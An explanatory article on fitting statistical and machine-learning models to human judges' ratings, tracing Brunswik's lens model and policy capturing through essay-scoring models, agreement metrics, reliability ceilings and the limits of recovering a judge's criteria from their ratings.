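# Modelling human judges with machine learning: how closely a model can match their ratings, and how much of their criteria it can recover

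## What it means to model a judge

A "judge" here is any person or group whose ratings or decisions someone models, such as people who rate essays, job applicants or patients as part of their work. Modelling a judge means fitting a statistical or machine-learning model to past cases and the ratings the judge gave them, so that it predicts how the same judge would rate a new case.

Suppose a grader scores 1,000 essays on a scale from 1 to 6, and a model trained on 800 of them predicts the scores of the other 200 to within a point almost every time. The model may still not show what the grader was looking for. If it relies mostly on length, the grader may like long essays, or may like well-developed arguments, which take more words, and not consider length at all. In the second case, length is a proxy, a measurable feature that is correlated with the grader's criteria but isn't one of them.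 The 1,000 scores may fit both explanations about equally well.

A model that takes over a judge's work is a stand-in. The Texas Education Agency, for example, trains engines to score written exam answers using 3,000 human-scored essays, The Austin Chronicle reports. The engine scores each answer first, and at least 25 percent of answers then go to human scorers, according to the agency. The Texas Tribune (2024) put the savings at $15 million to $20 million a year. Online platforms also use stand-ins for human moderators to flag abusive comments, and AI developers use models of people's preferences to train chatbots and to grade the chatbots' answers.

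### Predicting, replacing, recovering

Someone may model a judge to predict the judge's ratings, to replace the judge, or to recover the judge's criteria. People often conflate these aims, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Prediction is the easiest to check. The model can use any method, as long as it produces the rating the judge would have given on cases not used in its training.

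A model that replaces a judge has to handle cases unlike the ones it was built from, but it doesn't have to reproduce the judge's lapses, and it can do the job better without them. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a practice psychologists called bootstrapping, in which a weighted-sum model of an expert's judgements is used in the expert's place. In one study he cites, psychology students at the University of Illinois read ten background, aptitude and personality measures for other graduate students and predicted their first-year grades. For every one of these judges, the model of the judge predicted the actual grades better than the judge did. The usual explanation is that the model applies the judge's weights the same way each time, while the judge is inconsistent.

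Consistency does harm, though, when the judge is biased. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, points to experiments in which academic reviewers marked down papers with surprising new findings. Because reviewers are inconsistent, one of them may still accept such a paper, but a model that applied their bias with perfect consistency would reject it every time.

Recovering a judge's criteria means finding which considerations actually affect the rating and how the judge combines them. Asking the judge may not reveal this. Armstrong imagines an interviewer who believes that she is attending to job skills while the candidates' height, weight, looks and accent sway her. The difference may not matter to an employer who only wants to forecast her ratings, but it matters to a candidate she marks down for their accent.

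### Cues, hidden information and noise

Some notation makes the gap between these aims easier to see. Let x stand for the recorded cues, meaning the features of a case that the model receives as input. For an essay these might be its length and its count of spelling errors, or the whole text. Let z stand for the hidden information: anything that affects the judge's rating but is not among the model's inputs. The grader may recognise the handwriting, or may have just read a much better essay. The rating y is then

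y = f(x, z) + ε

where f is the judge's way of turning information into a rating, and ε is noise, the part that would come out differently if the judge rated the same case again in the same circumstances.

The model is a function of the cues alone, g(x). Whoever fits it chooses g so that g(x) falls as close as possible to y across the training cases. If closeness means small squared errors, and if the data are plentiful and the model flexible, g approaches a definite limit, which is the average rating the judge gives to cases with those cues:

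g(x) → E[y | x] = E[f(x, z) | x]

The noise drops out because it averages to zero, while the model averages over the hidden information, z. The model can't distinguish the part of z's effect that x doesn't predict from noise. When z is correlated with x, as the quality of an argument may be with its length, part of z's effect appears in g as though x had produced it. Fitting the model yields only g, which is not enough to recover the judge's criteria because that requires knowing f.

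### From the lens model to policy capturing

Psychologists had a picture of this situation long before machine learning. Egon Brunswik, who studied perception in the first half of the twentieth century, started from the point that people have no direct access to most of what they need to know. The distance of an object is an example. Its colour, its clarity and its image on the retina are all cues to how far away it is, and any of them can mislead. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, lay out the scheme he arrived at. On one side is the world, with the fact that the person wants to know. On the other side is the person's judgement. The cues lie between them, like a lens through which the person views the object. (The lens image itself came from Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, who drew it in his private notebooks.)

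Each cue in the lens model has two separate strengths. Its ecological validity is how closely it correlates with the outcome, meaning what later turns out to be true, and its utilisation is how closely it correlates with the judgement. For example, today's temperature might correlate strongly with tomorrow's weather but only weakly with a forecaster's prediction of it, or the reverse. Older psychology papers call the outcome "the criterion", which is confusing because it has nothing to do with the judge's criteria.

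A model that closely matches a judge's ratings can still fail when validated against the outcome the judge is trying to predict. Corn judging is an example. In the 1910s American experts rated ears of corn in the spring to predict the size of the crop. As Armstrong tells it, a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears and found that they largely agreed with one another. A model of a typical expert followed the experts' ratings closely but had only a small correlation with the actual yield. The experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, drew on this work to argue that one could study thinking jobs as systematically as manual ones.

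Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, took the lens model from perception to clinical psychology in 1955. He proposed treating the clinician as "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model", in a phrase that Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, quote from his paper. His student Todd had asked ten clinicians to judge the intelligence of 78 patients from their results on the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond fitted a separate equation to each clinician, using four Rorschach scores as cues and 39 of the patients as training cases, and then predicted that clinician's judgements of the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and judgement was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. The clinicians' own judgements had a median correlation of only 0.47 with the patients' measured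 IQ. Hammond's equations were much better at predicting the clinicians than the clinicians were at predicting intelligence. (A later formula, the lens model equation, breaks a judge's accuracy down into parts.)

In the same study, the median correlation between the clinicians' judgements and IQ rose from 0.47 to 0.64 when they could also read the record of what patients had said during the test. The words evidently helped the clinicians, but a model of those better-informed judgements that received only the four scores would not have had them. They would have been hidden information, part of the model's z.

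Paul Hoffman of the Oregon Research Institute wanted to close that gap by controlling what the judges saw. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, argues that anyone who wants to know how a judge combines information must first specify completely what information the judge has. He therefore reduced each patient to a list of numbers or categories and gave every judge the same list and nothing else. In the notation above, he tried to make z empty. This made the task less realistic, since clinicians ordinarily interview people and can use whatever they notice. Hoffman accepted this because he thought experiments could not assess the contribution of such material in an uncontrolled setting.

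The name "policy capturing" came out of Lackland Air Force Base in Texas around 1960. Joe Ward, a researcher there, recalls the reasoning in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"*. His group wanted to assign recruits to jobs so as to maximise their total value to the Air Force, but everyone objected that nobody knew each person's value in each job. The group replied that, in that case, the Air Force could do without its job counsellors and assign people at random. Since the counsellors were probably achieving something, the researchers decided to fit regressions to their decisions and use the predictions as the missing values. They first planned the method as a substitute for the counsellors' judgment, although its name suggests recovering the criteria behind it.

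The procedure is simple enough. A researcher works out which cues the judge might be using, from interviews, written guidelines and observation, then assembles cases in which those cues vary and collects a judgement on each. Linear regression finds the weights in

ŷ = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where ŷ is the predicted rating, a is a constant, and each b is the amount by which the predicted rating moves when that cue rises by one unit and the others stay put. An ordinary forecasting model has the same form, but its weights come from outcomes. In policy capturing they come from the judge. Careful researchers hold some cases back to test the equation and show others twice to see whether the judge is consistent. According to Dhami and Mumpower's review, the equations typically fit well and contain about three cues that matter, even when the judge had more to go on.

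What the weights can mean depends partly on which cases the judge rates and whether the study includes the outcome. In real cases the cues tend to rise and fall together, which makes their separate weights hard to estimate. Armstrong therefore suggests using more than 100 real cases, or as few as 20 if the researcher invents cases in which the cues vary independently. Invented cases have a drawback, though. Thomas Stewart, who worked in Hammond's tradition, complains in the Brunswik Society comments that policy-capturing studies often give people unfamiliar tasks, and that they generally leave out the world's side of the lens. He prefers the term "judgment analysis" for work that keeps both sides, though usage has never settled. Sometimes a study has to leave out the outcome because there isn't one, as with essay grading, where no later event will show that an essay deserved a 4.

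The other choice is which cues to keep. Armstrong advises discarding any cue whose weight has the opposite sign from what the expert believes. This may be sensible for a forecaster, since it protects against flukes in a small sample. But it is bad advice for someone trying to recover an expert's criteria, because it removes evidence that the expert is wrong about how they judge. Armstrong's own interviewer shows that experts can be wrong about this.

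### Paramorphic models

Hoffman argued that even a model that fits a judge's ratings perfectly would not reveal how the judge reached them. His example is a judge who works from two cues, X and Y, and whose ratings X + Y predicts very well. The formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because X² + Y² + 2XY equals (X + Y)², so the two formulas give the same number whenever the sum is not negative. Ratings alone, however many there are, therefore cannot show whether the judge adds the cues or instead squares and multiplies them, adds the results and takes the square root.

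Hoffman borrowed the term *paramorphic* from mineralogy to describe a model that predicts a judge's ratings but may not show how the judge reaches them. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, and mineralogists call one a paramorph of the other. A paramorphic model is like the formula, which is correct and useful for prediction but doesn't describe the underlying structure. Dawes later gave the term a stronger meaning, that judges do not compute a weighted average even though one can simulate them. Hoffman, more cautiously, wrote that nobody knows how completely or accurately the model represents the underlying process, which leaves open the possibility that some judges do compute a weighted average.

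It is easy to confuse matching a judge's ratings with describing how the judge reaches them. In 1964 Hammond and his co-authors wrote that clinicians' inferences were "nearly identical with the multiple-regression procedure both in function and in content". They had evidence for the similarity in function, but the similarity in content did not follow from it, and in 1996 Hammond called his emphasis on regression a "sin of commission". Researchers have since matched people's judgements with quite different rules, including some in which a single cue decides the case regardless of the others.

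Hoffman took up a study by another researcher, Martin, who had interviewed five counselling psychologists about how they rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. One of them, whom Hoffman calls Psychologist D, said that he looked for patterns, that some scores counted only in pairs, and that most counted only when they were extreme. Hoffman sets out a model that follows this description. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with D's ratings, while those of a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman remarked that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. That may be so, but his algebra is a reason to hesitate. A weighted sum can closely match the ratings of a judge who looks for patterns if most of the profiles are unremarkable, and Hoffman himself warned against generalising from one psychologist.

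He also asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each had mattered to them. Two of them had rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues. For one judge, the best weighted sum of the cues had a correlation of 0.948 with the ratings, about as high as the judge's consistency allowed, but the points differed markedly from the fitted weights on three cues. For the other, the correlation was lower, at 0.829, but the points and the weights agreed well. Two judges are weak evidence, but in this pair the model that predicted better matched the judge's own account less well. The better-predicted judge may still have had self-knowledge. Later work by Reilly and Doherty, which Dhami and Mumpower describe, found that people were quite good at picking out their own set of weights from among other people's. Some of the mismatch may come from the difficulty of putting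 a policy into numbers.

None of this bothered Hoffman much. He thought a model's purpose was to predict and to yield testable consequences, and that it need not resemble anything inside the judge. The student who wants to understand a grade can accept part of that view. Adding two cues gives every possible essay the same score as squaring their sum and taking the root, so the student loses nothing by not knowing which the grader did. But rewarding length and rewarding a developed argument are different policies, which score most ordinary essays alike and a long, empty one differently. If the grader's 1,000 essays included very few of those, the scores provide almost no evidence of which policy the grader used.

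## Fitting a model to ratings and measuring agreement

Building a stand-in takes much the same steps as policy capturing, whatever the kind of model: collecting ratings, choosing the inputs, setting some cases aside, fitting the model to the rest and testing it on the cases set aside. *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example because it applies these steps to several kinds of model, using the same 17,307 argumentative essays, scored from 1 to 6.

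### The fitting procedure

The set of ratings limits what any model can learn. In this set, 6,280 essays scored 3 and only 156 scored 6, so the data contained few examples of what earns a 6. Without some repeat ratings of the same essays, nobody can tell how much of the variation in scores is noise.

The choice of inputs then determines what information is hidden from the model. Inputs can describe more than the item being rated. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with a chatbot after reading a web page that described it accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. Before using it, people who had read the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the deflated one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. A model of these ratings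 that received only the conversations would have to treat the effect of the web page as noise. If the model also received a record of which page each person read, that record would be a contextual variable, an input that describes the circumstances of the judgement.

Wang and colleagues then split their essays, putting 80 percent in a training set and dividing the rest equally between a validation set and a test set, with 1,731 essays in each. They fitted the models on the training set and used the validation set to make choices along the way, keeping the version of each model that agreed best with the graders on it. Luck probably raised that version's agreement on those essays slightly, so the final figure has to come from the test set.

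A random split only shows how well the model does on more cases of the same kind. If the model will be used on new essay questions or new products, the test set should consist of whole questions or products that were left out of training. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, with 57 surveys that each asked shoppers to rate an idea for one personal care product. They trained a model on half of the surveys and tested it on the other half.

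Fitting means adjusting the model until its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, is as low as possible on the training set. Squared error, the loss used in the previous section, moves predictions towards the judge's average rating for cases with the same cues, while absolute error moves them towards the median rating. Cross-entropy, another common choice, trains the model to give each possible rating a probability, such as a 60 percent chance that an essay gets a 4 and a 40 percent chance that it gets a 3.

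### What the main kinds of model assume

Linear regression, the method behind policy capturing, assumes that a cue's weight stays the same whatever the values of that cue and the others. An extra spelling error therefore lowers the predicted rating of a brilliant essay as much as that of a poor one. Someone who suspects that one cue's effect depends on another can add the product of the two as an input, but they have to think of it first. But the method needs few ratings, and 39 patients were enough for Hammond.

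Tree ensembles drop the assumption of fixed weights. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an essay has more than 300 words and then whether it has more than five spelling errors. Cases that end up in the same group get the same prediction. A single tree is crude, so programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM add up the predictions of many small trees, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left. This picks up thresholds and combinations of cues that nobody specified. The method still relies on someone having computed the cues that matter in advance. Its predictions also stop changing outside the range of the training cases, so an essay twice as long as any in the training set gets no more credit for length than the longest one there.

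A fine-tuned language model doesn't need a list of cues. It has already learned to predict words in large amounts of text, and fine-tuning trains it further on the judge's cases to predict the ratings. This assumes that the judge was responding to the text and that the model receives all of it. BERT and DeBERTa, two of the models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned, took in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer essays were cut off. The graders had presumably read to the end, so they had information that was hidden from the models.

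The best fine-tuned model reached a kappa of 0.790 on the test set (1 is perfect agreement). A vote among two tree ensembles and a neural network, all using features computed from the whole essay, reached 0.822. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to truncating essays for the fine-tuned models, but truncation can't fully explain it, because models that accept 4,096 tokens did no better in their study than those that accept 512.

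### Scores from pairwise choices

Some judges choose between items instead of rating them. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item i a positive strength πᵢ and sets the probability that the judge prefers i to j at

P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

With λ = log π as the item's score, the same model becomes

log [P(i over j) / P(j over i)] = λᵢ − λⱼ

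so the difference between two scores gives the odds. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who worked it out for chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a grader prefers essay A to essay B in three comparisons out of four, and B to C in two out of three. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so A's score is log 3 ≈ 1.10 above B's, and B's is log 2 ≈ 0.69 above C's. The odds multiply, so the model gives odds of 6 to 1 that the grader would prefer A to C, a probability of 86 percent, even though the grader never compared them. To score an essay that appears in no comparison, one makes λ a function of the essay's features and fits that function to the choices.

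The scores are only relative. Adding 10 to every λ changes none of the probabilities, so a grader who thinks all the essays are bad can produce the same scores as one who admires them all. If one essay wins every comparison, no finite score is high enough for it. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for every score to be finite, which is that however the items are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other.

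The strongest assumption is that one score per item is enough to predict the judge's choices. A judge might prefer A to B for its argument, B to C for its style, and C to A because it is shorter. If the judge makes these same choices every time, the fitted scores are equal and the model gives each option in a pair a 50% chance, even though the choices are completely predictable.

### Comparing ratings case by case

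Suppose now that the judge gave n test cases the ratings h₁ … hₙ and the model gave them m₁ … mₙ. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

where h̄ and m̄ are the two averages. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope and height, and −1 when they lie on a falling one. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it is 1 whenever the model puts the cases in the judge's order.

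The root mean squared error, or RMSE, measures the typical distance between the two ratings of a case, in points of the scale, and gives large misses extra weight:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²]

Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual statistic in essay scoring, compares the squared disagreements with those that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here i and j are now two possible scores on a scale with N levels. Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases that got i from the judge and j from the model. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if each gave every score as often as before but assigned the scores to cases at random. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level.

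The correction for chance is useful because raw agreement can be high on a short scale even when the ratings are unrelated. Two people who pick numbers from 1 to 5 at random will be within a point of each other 52 percent of the time. The model in the opening example came within a point of the grader almost every time, but a model that gave every essay a 3 would do the same if the grader rarely went outside 2 to 4.

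### Comparing whole sets of ratings

A distribution distance ignores which case received which rating and compares the two sets of ratings as wholes. Let F(x) be the share of ratings at or below x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the judge's curve and the model's, and the Wasserstein distance is the whole area between them:

KS = maxₓ |F_m(x) − F_h(x)|

W = ∫ |F_m(x) − F_h(x)| dx

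The second measure is also called the earth mover's distance, because it is the least work needed to turn one pile of ratings into the other. For two sets of equal size, it equals the average absolute difference between paired ratings after both sets are sorted.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence works from the shares P and Q that the two sets have at each possible rating, and from their average M = ½(P + Q):

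JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. It doesn't account for the order of the ratings. If a judge gives every case a 5, a model that gives every case a 4 and a model that gives every case a 1 both have a divergence of 1, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 4. For this reason, *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which compares models' opinions with those of survey respondents, uses the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered answers and the Wasserstein distance for ordered ones.

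### A worked example

Suppose a judge gives five cases the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and four models score the same cases.

| Model | Scores | Pearson | RMSE | Kappa | KS | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 2.83 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| D | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined | 1.41 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

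Model A ranks the cases in the same order as the judge, but its scores are closer to the middle of the scale. Both correlations are perfect, but if the pass mark were 4.5, A would fail the one case that the judge passed. Model B reverses the judge's order but uses each score as often as the judge does, so both distribution distances are 0. Anyone who looked only at those distances would conclude that B was a perfect substitute for the judge.

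Model C always scores one point too low, which does not affect its correlation either. Model D gives every case the average score, so its scores contain no information about how the cases differ, but its RMSE is half of B's. If C scored two points too low instead of one, its RMSE would be 2, worse than D's, even though adding two points to each one would make its scores perfect.

Kappa catches all four failures but doesn't tell A's from C's. A formula that Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, takes from earlier statistical work shows why:

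κ ≈ r · 2σₘσₕ / [σₘ² + σₕ² + (m̄ − h̄)²]

where σₘ and σₕ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. Kappa is roughly the correlation times a factor that drops below 1 when the spreads differ, as with A, or when the averages differ, as with C. Here the two happen to cost the same. The difference matters in practice, since an offset is easy to correct. *Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality* (2026) compares two automatic raters on 15,000 app screens and recommends reporting kappa a second time with any constant offset removed.

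Real data can show the same conflict between correlation and distribution. Maier and colleagues, some of whom work for Colgate-Palmolive, prompted language models to answer the product surveys as if they were particular shoppers. When they asked GPT-4o directly for a number from 1 to 5, its average product ratings correlated with the human averages about 80 percent as strongly as two halves of the human panel correlated with each other. But it mostly answered 3, where people mostly answered 4 or 5, and the similarity of the distributions (1 minus the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance) was only 0.26. Gemini 2.0 Flash did the reverse when used with a different method and no description of the shopper. The similarity was 0.91, but the correlation fell to 50 percent of the human figure, from 92 percent with the descriptions, which made its answers much less useful for choosing a product.

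Model D also has real counterparts. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether language models can fill in personality questionnaires as specific people would, and finds that many get a low average error by giving answers close to the population average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only a partial one. Distribution distances might not reveal this kind of failure, because a model can reproduce the spread of a population while assigning the answers to the wrong people. These measures remain popular partly because they don't require matching each simulated person to a real one. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives this as the reason they are more widely available, though arguably less informative.

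### The spread of votes on one item

The distributions so far have been across items, with one rating per item. When several people rate the same item, their votes also form a distribution. Suppose ten people vote on whether each of two comments is abusive. They might split five to five on both, or all ten might call the first abusive and the second not abusive. Either way, half of the pooled votes are yes and half are no, so a distance calculated on the pooled votes doesn't distinguish two controversial comments from two obvious ones.

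To test whether a model predicts disagreement, researchers have to calculate the distance between the human and model distributions for each item, then average the distances. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) does this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for the emotions that people and models read into short texts. It also checks whether the models are unsure about the same texts that divide people. A model can predict the average rating well and still fail both tests, since an average of 3 can come from ten people who all chose 3 or from five who chose 1 and five who chose 5.

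### Agreement ceilings

A correlation of 0.8 may be poor or nearly perfect, depending on how noisy the ratings are. Write a rating as y = t + ε, where t is the average that would emerge if the judge rated the same case many times and ε is the noise. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from t:

ρ = var(t) / [var(t) + var(ε)]

The best possible model would predict t exactly. Since t has nothing to do with the noise, its covariance with y is just var(t), and its correlation with y is

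var(t) / [sd(t) · sd(y)] = sd(t) / sd(y) = √ρ

If single ratings have a reliability of 0.7, no model can correlate with them above √0.7 (about 0.84), except by luck on a small test set.

Averaging several ratings raises the ceiling because the noise partly cancels. The mean of k ratings has a reliability of kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], a result known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Two ratings with a reliability of 0.7 each make an average with a reliability of 0.82 and a ceiling of 0.91. The gain is larger when single ratings are very noisy. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which deals with how safe street images look to people, puts the reliability of one rating at only about 0.14. The ceiling is then about 0.37 for a single rating, 0.78 for the average of ten and 0.87 for the average of twenty. (These formulas assume equally noisy ratings for every item.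 Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a ceiling for the common case where some items get noisier ratings than others.)

For a model of one judge, the relevant reliability is how closely that judge's repeated ratings of the same items agree. Most datasets instead have a few ratings of each item from different people, and a reliability calculated from those ratings counts every lasting difference of opinion as noise. A model of one judge could therefore exceed a ceiling calculated from the disagreements among several.

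The ceiling also doesn't account for information that the judge has and the model lacks. If a grader recognises a student's handwriting and lets it affect the score on both occasions, the effect belongs to t because it repeats. A model that receives only the typed text can't predict that effect. When a model falls well below the ceiling, the gap alone therefore can't show whether the model is badly fitted or lacks information the judge had.

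Uto shows that an essay-scoring model can generally reach a higher kappa with human scores than two human graders reach with each other, although many researchers have treated the kappa between graders as the upper limit. The model is usually compared with the mean of two graders' scores, which has half the noise variance of a single score, and its own predictions need not be noisy. When two graders are compared with each other, both sets of scores are noisy and neither is averaged.

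Uto derives two ceilings to use instead. Let ρ₁ be the reliability of a single grader and ρ_Y that of the two-grader mean. The theoretical ceiling is √ρ_Y, for a model that predicts the true score perfectly. The human-like ceiling is √(ρ₁ρ_Y), for a model whose errors are as large as one grader's. Both are derived for correlation, but they also apply to kappa, because the second factor in the worked example's kappa formula is 1 when the model's scores have the same mean and spread as the target. With a single-grader reliability of 0.7, human–human kappa would be at most about 0.70, while the human-like ceiling would be about 0.76 and the theoretical ceiling about 0.91.

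Human–human kappa becomes more misleading as graders get noisier. In a simulation with scores from 0 to 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, Uto found that two graders agreed with a kappa of 0.482, while perfect predictions reached 0.797. Uto's formula estimated the kappa for perfect predictions at 0.806. He then applied the formula to two public sets of essays: ASAP, which covers eight writing tasks, and ELLIPSE, which has six separate scores for essays by English learners. The table gives the average kappas.

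| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Human–human kappa | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE the stronger model is far above human–human kappa, and someone who took that for the limit would think the problem solved. It is still 0.13 below the theoretical ceiling. (The published models used slightly different targets or test essays, so the comparison is approximate.)

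Uto's formulas assume that the graders' errors are independent. He notes that if graders share a bias, averaging does not remove it, and the true ceiling for an ideal model may be lower than the estimate. But a trained model may exceed that ceiling by learning the bias. If all the graders overrate long essays, a model that also overrates them will match the graders more closely than one that judges the essays correctly.

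The two ceilings can be very far apart when the target is an average of many people's ratings. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average of 80 raters' fluency ratings has a reliability of 0.979, which puts the theoretical ceiling for correlation at about 0.99. One trained rater correlates with that average at only about 0.6. A model at 0.7 would match the average better than a typical rater does but would still be far below the theoretical ceiling.

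### How many raters a model is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, measure a model's performance by its rater equivalence, the size of the smallest panel of people that would predict another person's rating as well as the model does. The calculation needs items that many people have rated. For each item, they hold out one person's rating, combine the ratings of k other people to predict it, and score the prediction. Repeating this with many random choices of people, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, gives a curve that rises as the panel grows. They also score the model on held-out ratings, and its rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's score.

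The held-out rating comes from one person rather than a majority vote because a majority vote hides how much people disagree. If 60 percent of people would call a comment a personal attack, a program that labels it an attack agrees with 60 percent of them, but it agrees with the majority of a large panel nearly every time. Resnick and colleagues argue that 60 percent is the right figure where people can legitimately differ. Where the question has a factual answer, such as whether a patient has a tumour, they would rather score the model against that answer. They also warn against comparing a model's correlation with a majority vote to one person's correlation with another. Uto found much the same mismatch in essay scoring.

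They calculated how many human raters each of three existing systems was equivalent to. A program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was equivalent to 4.24 raters, or 7.63 after they adjusted its probabilities to match how often people saw an attack. Its developers had estimated between three and five, but they had scored it against the majority judgment of ten people and on a different selection of comments. A program that judged the credibility of news events from tweets was equivalent to 0.48 of a rater, which means that asking one person to rate 48 percent of the events and assuming the average answer for the rest would do as well.

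The number of raters a system is worth depends on how well the panel's ratings are combined, because a badly combined panel is easier to beat. The third system was Reddit's voting, which Resnick and colleagues used to predict which of two pictures people would prefer. It was worth 2.39 raters when they turned the panel's votes into sensible probabilities. It appeared to be worth 11.41 when they treated raw vote shares as probabilities, which gives a probability of 0 or 1 after a single vote. Even by the lower figure, the prediction does better than asking two people, although it uses only which picture had more net votes and no information about what either picture shows.

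## Why close agreement can leave the criteria unknown

A judge's criteria can remain unknown even when a model closely matches their ratings. The cues may be too closely correlated to separate, the judge may use information that the model lacks, or the model may combine the cues in the wrong way. Even a perfect model of the ratings may not show which beliefs and values produced them. Collecting more ratings helps with only some of these problems.

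### Correlated cues

Suppose a grader scores essays purely on the quality of their argument, x₁, and ignores their vocabulary, x₂. Both cues are in standard units, so each has a variance of 1. Students who argue well also tend to have large vocabularies, and the two cues correlate at 0.8. Someone now builds a model that simply adds them. The sum has a covariance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 with the grader's ratings and a variance of 1 + 1 + 2(0.8) = 3.6, so its correlation with the ratings is

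1.8 / √3.6 ≈ 0.95

The model puts half its weight on a cue that the grader ignores, yet it agrees with the grader almost perfectly. Noise in the ratings makes the mistake even harder to notice. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.7, the correct model correlates with them at 0.84 and the wrong one at 0.79.

Similar arithmetic explains a result in Dawes's *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. In a variety of situations, weighted sums predicted outcomes better than human judges did, and better than models of those judges, even when he chose the sizes of the weights at random and only made sure their signs were right. If random weights can predict that well, accurate prediction is weak evidence that a model's weights are right.

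With enough data, regression finds the right weights, provided that both cues are among the inputs and aren't perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, estimating each weight to a given precision takes 1/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.8 times as many essays as it would with uncorrelated cues. At 0.95 it takes about ten times as many.

Until then, many different models fit about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) explains that it leaves open which model to interpret. For the grader above, a model's weight on vocabulary can be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.29 times its weight on argument, and its predictions can still correlate with the ratings at about 0.99 or better. Some of those models imply that the grader rewards a large vocabulary, and others that the grader penalises it.

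One response is to examine all the near-best models and report the range of importance they give each cue. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends repeating this on resampled data, so that the answer doesn't depend on a few unusual cases. Reporting the range is more honest than interpreting only the highest-scoring model, but it usually covers only recorded variables. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) appears to be the first work to extend the approach to unrecorded ones.

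### Omitted variables

When the model lacks a cue that the judge uses, no number of ratings will fix its weights. Write the rating as

y = βx + γz + ε

where β and γ are the weights that the judge gives to the recorded cue x and the hidden information z. A regression of y on x alone has the slope cov(x, y)/var(x). Substituting for y, and using the fact that the noise has nothing to do with x, gives

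b = [β var(x) + γ cov(x, z)] / var(x) = β + γδ, where δ = cov(x, z) / var(x)

Here δ is how much z rises, on average, when x rises by one unit. Economists call the extra term, γδ, omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if the judge ignores z or z is uncorrelated with x.

Suppose a grader cares only about factual accuracy, and a model receives only the length of each essay. Accuracy and length are both in standard units and correlate at 0.6. Then β = 0, γ = 1 and δ = 0.6, so the model gives length a weight of 0.6 although the grader gives it none. The model's predictions also correlate with the ratings at 0.6. The data would look much the same if the grader really did give length a weight of 0.6 and based the rest of each rating on something unrelated to length.

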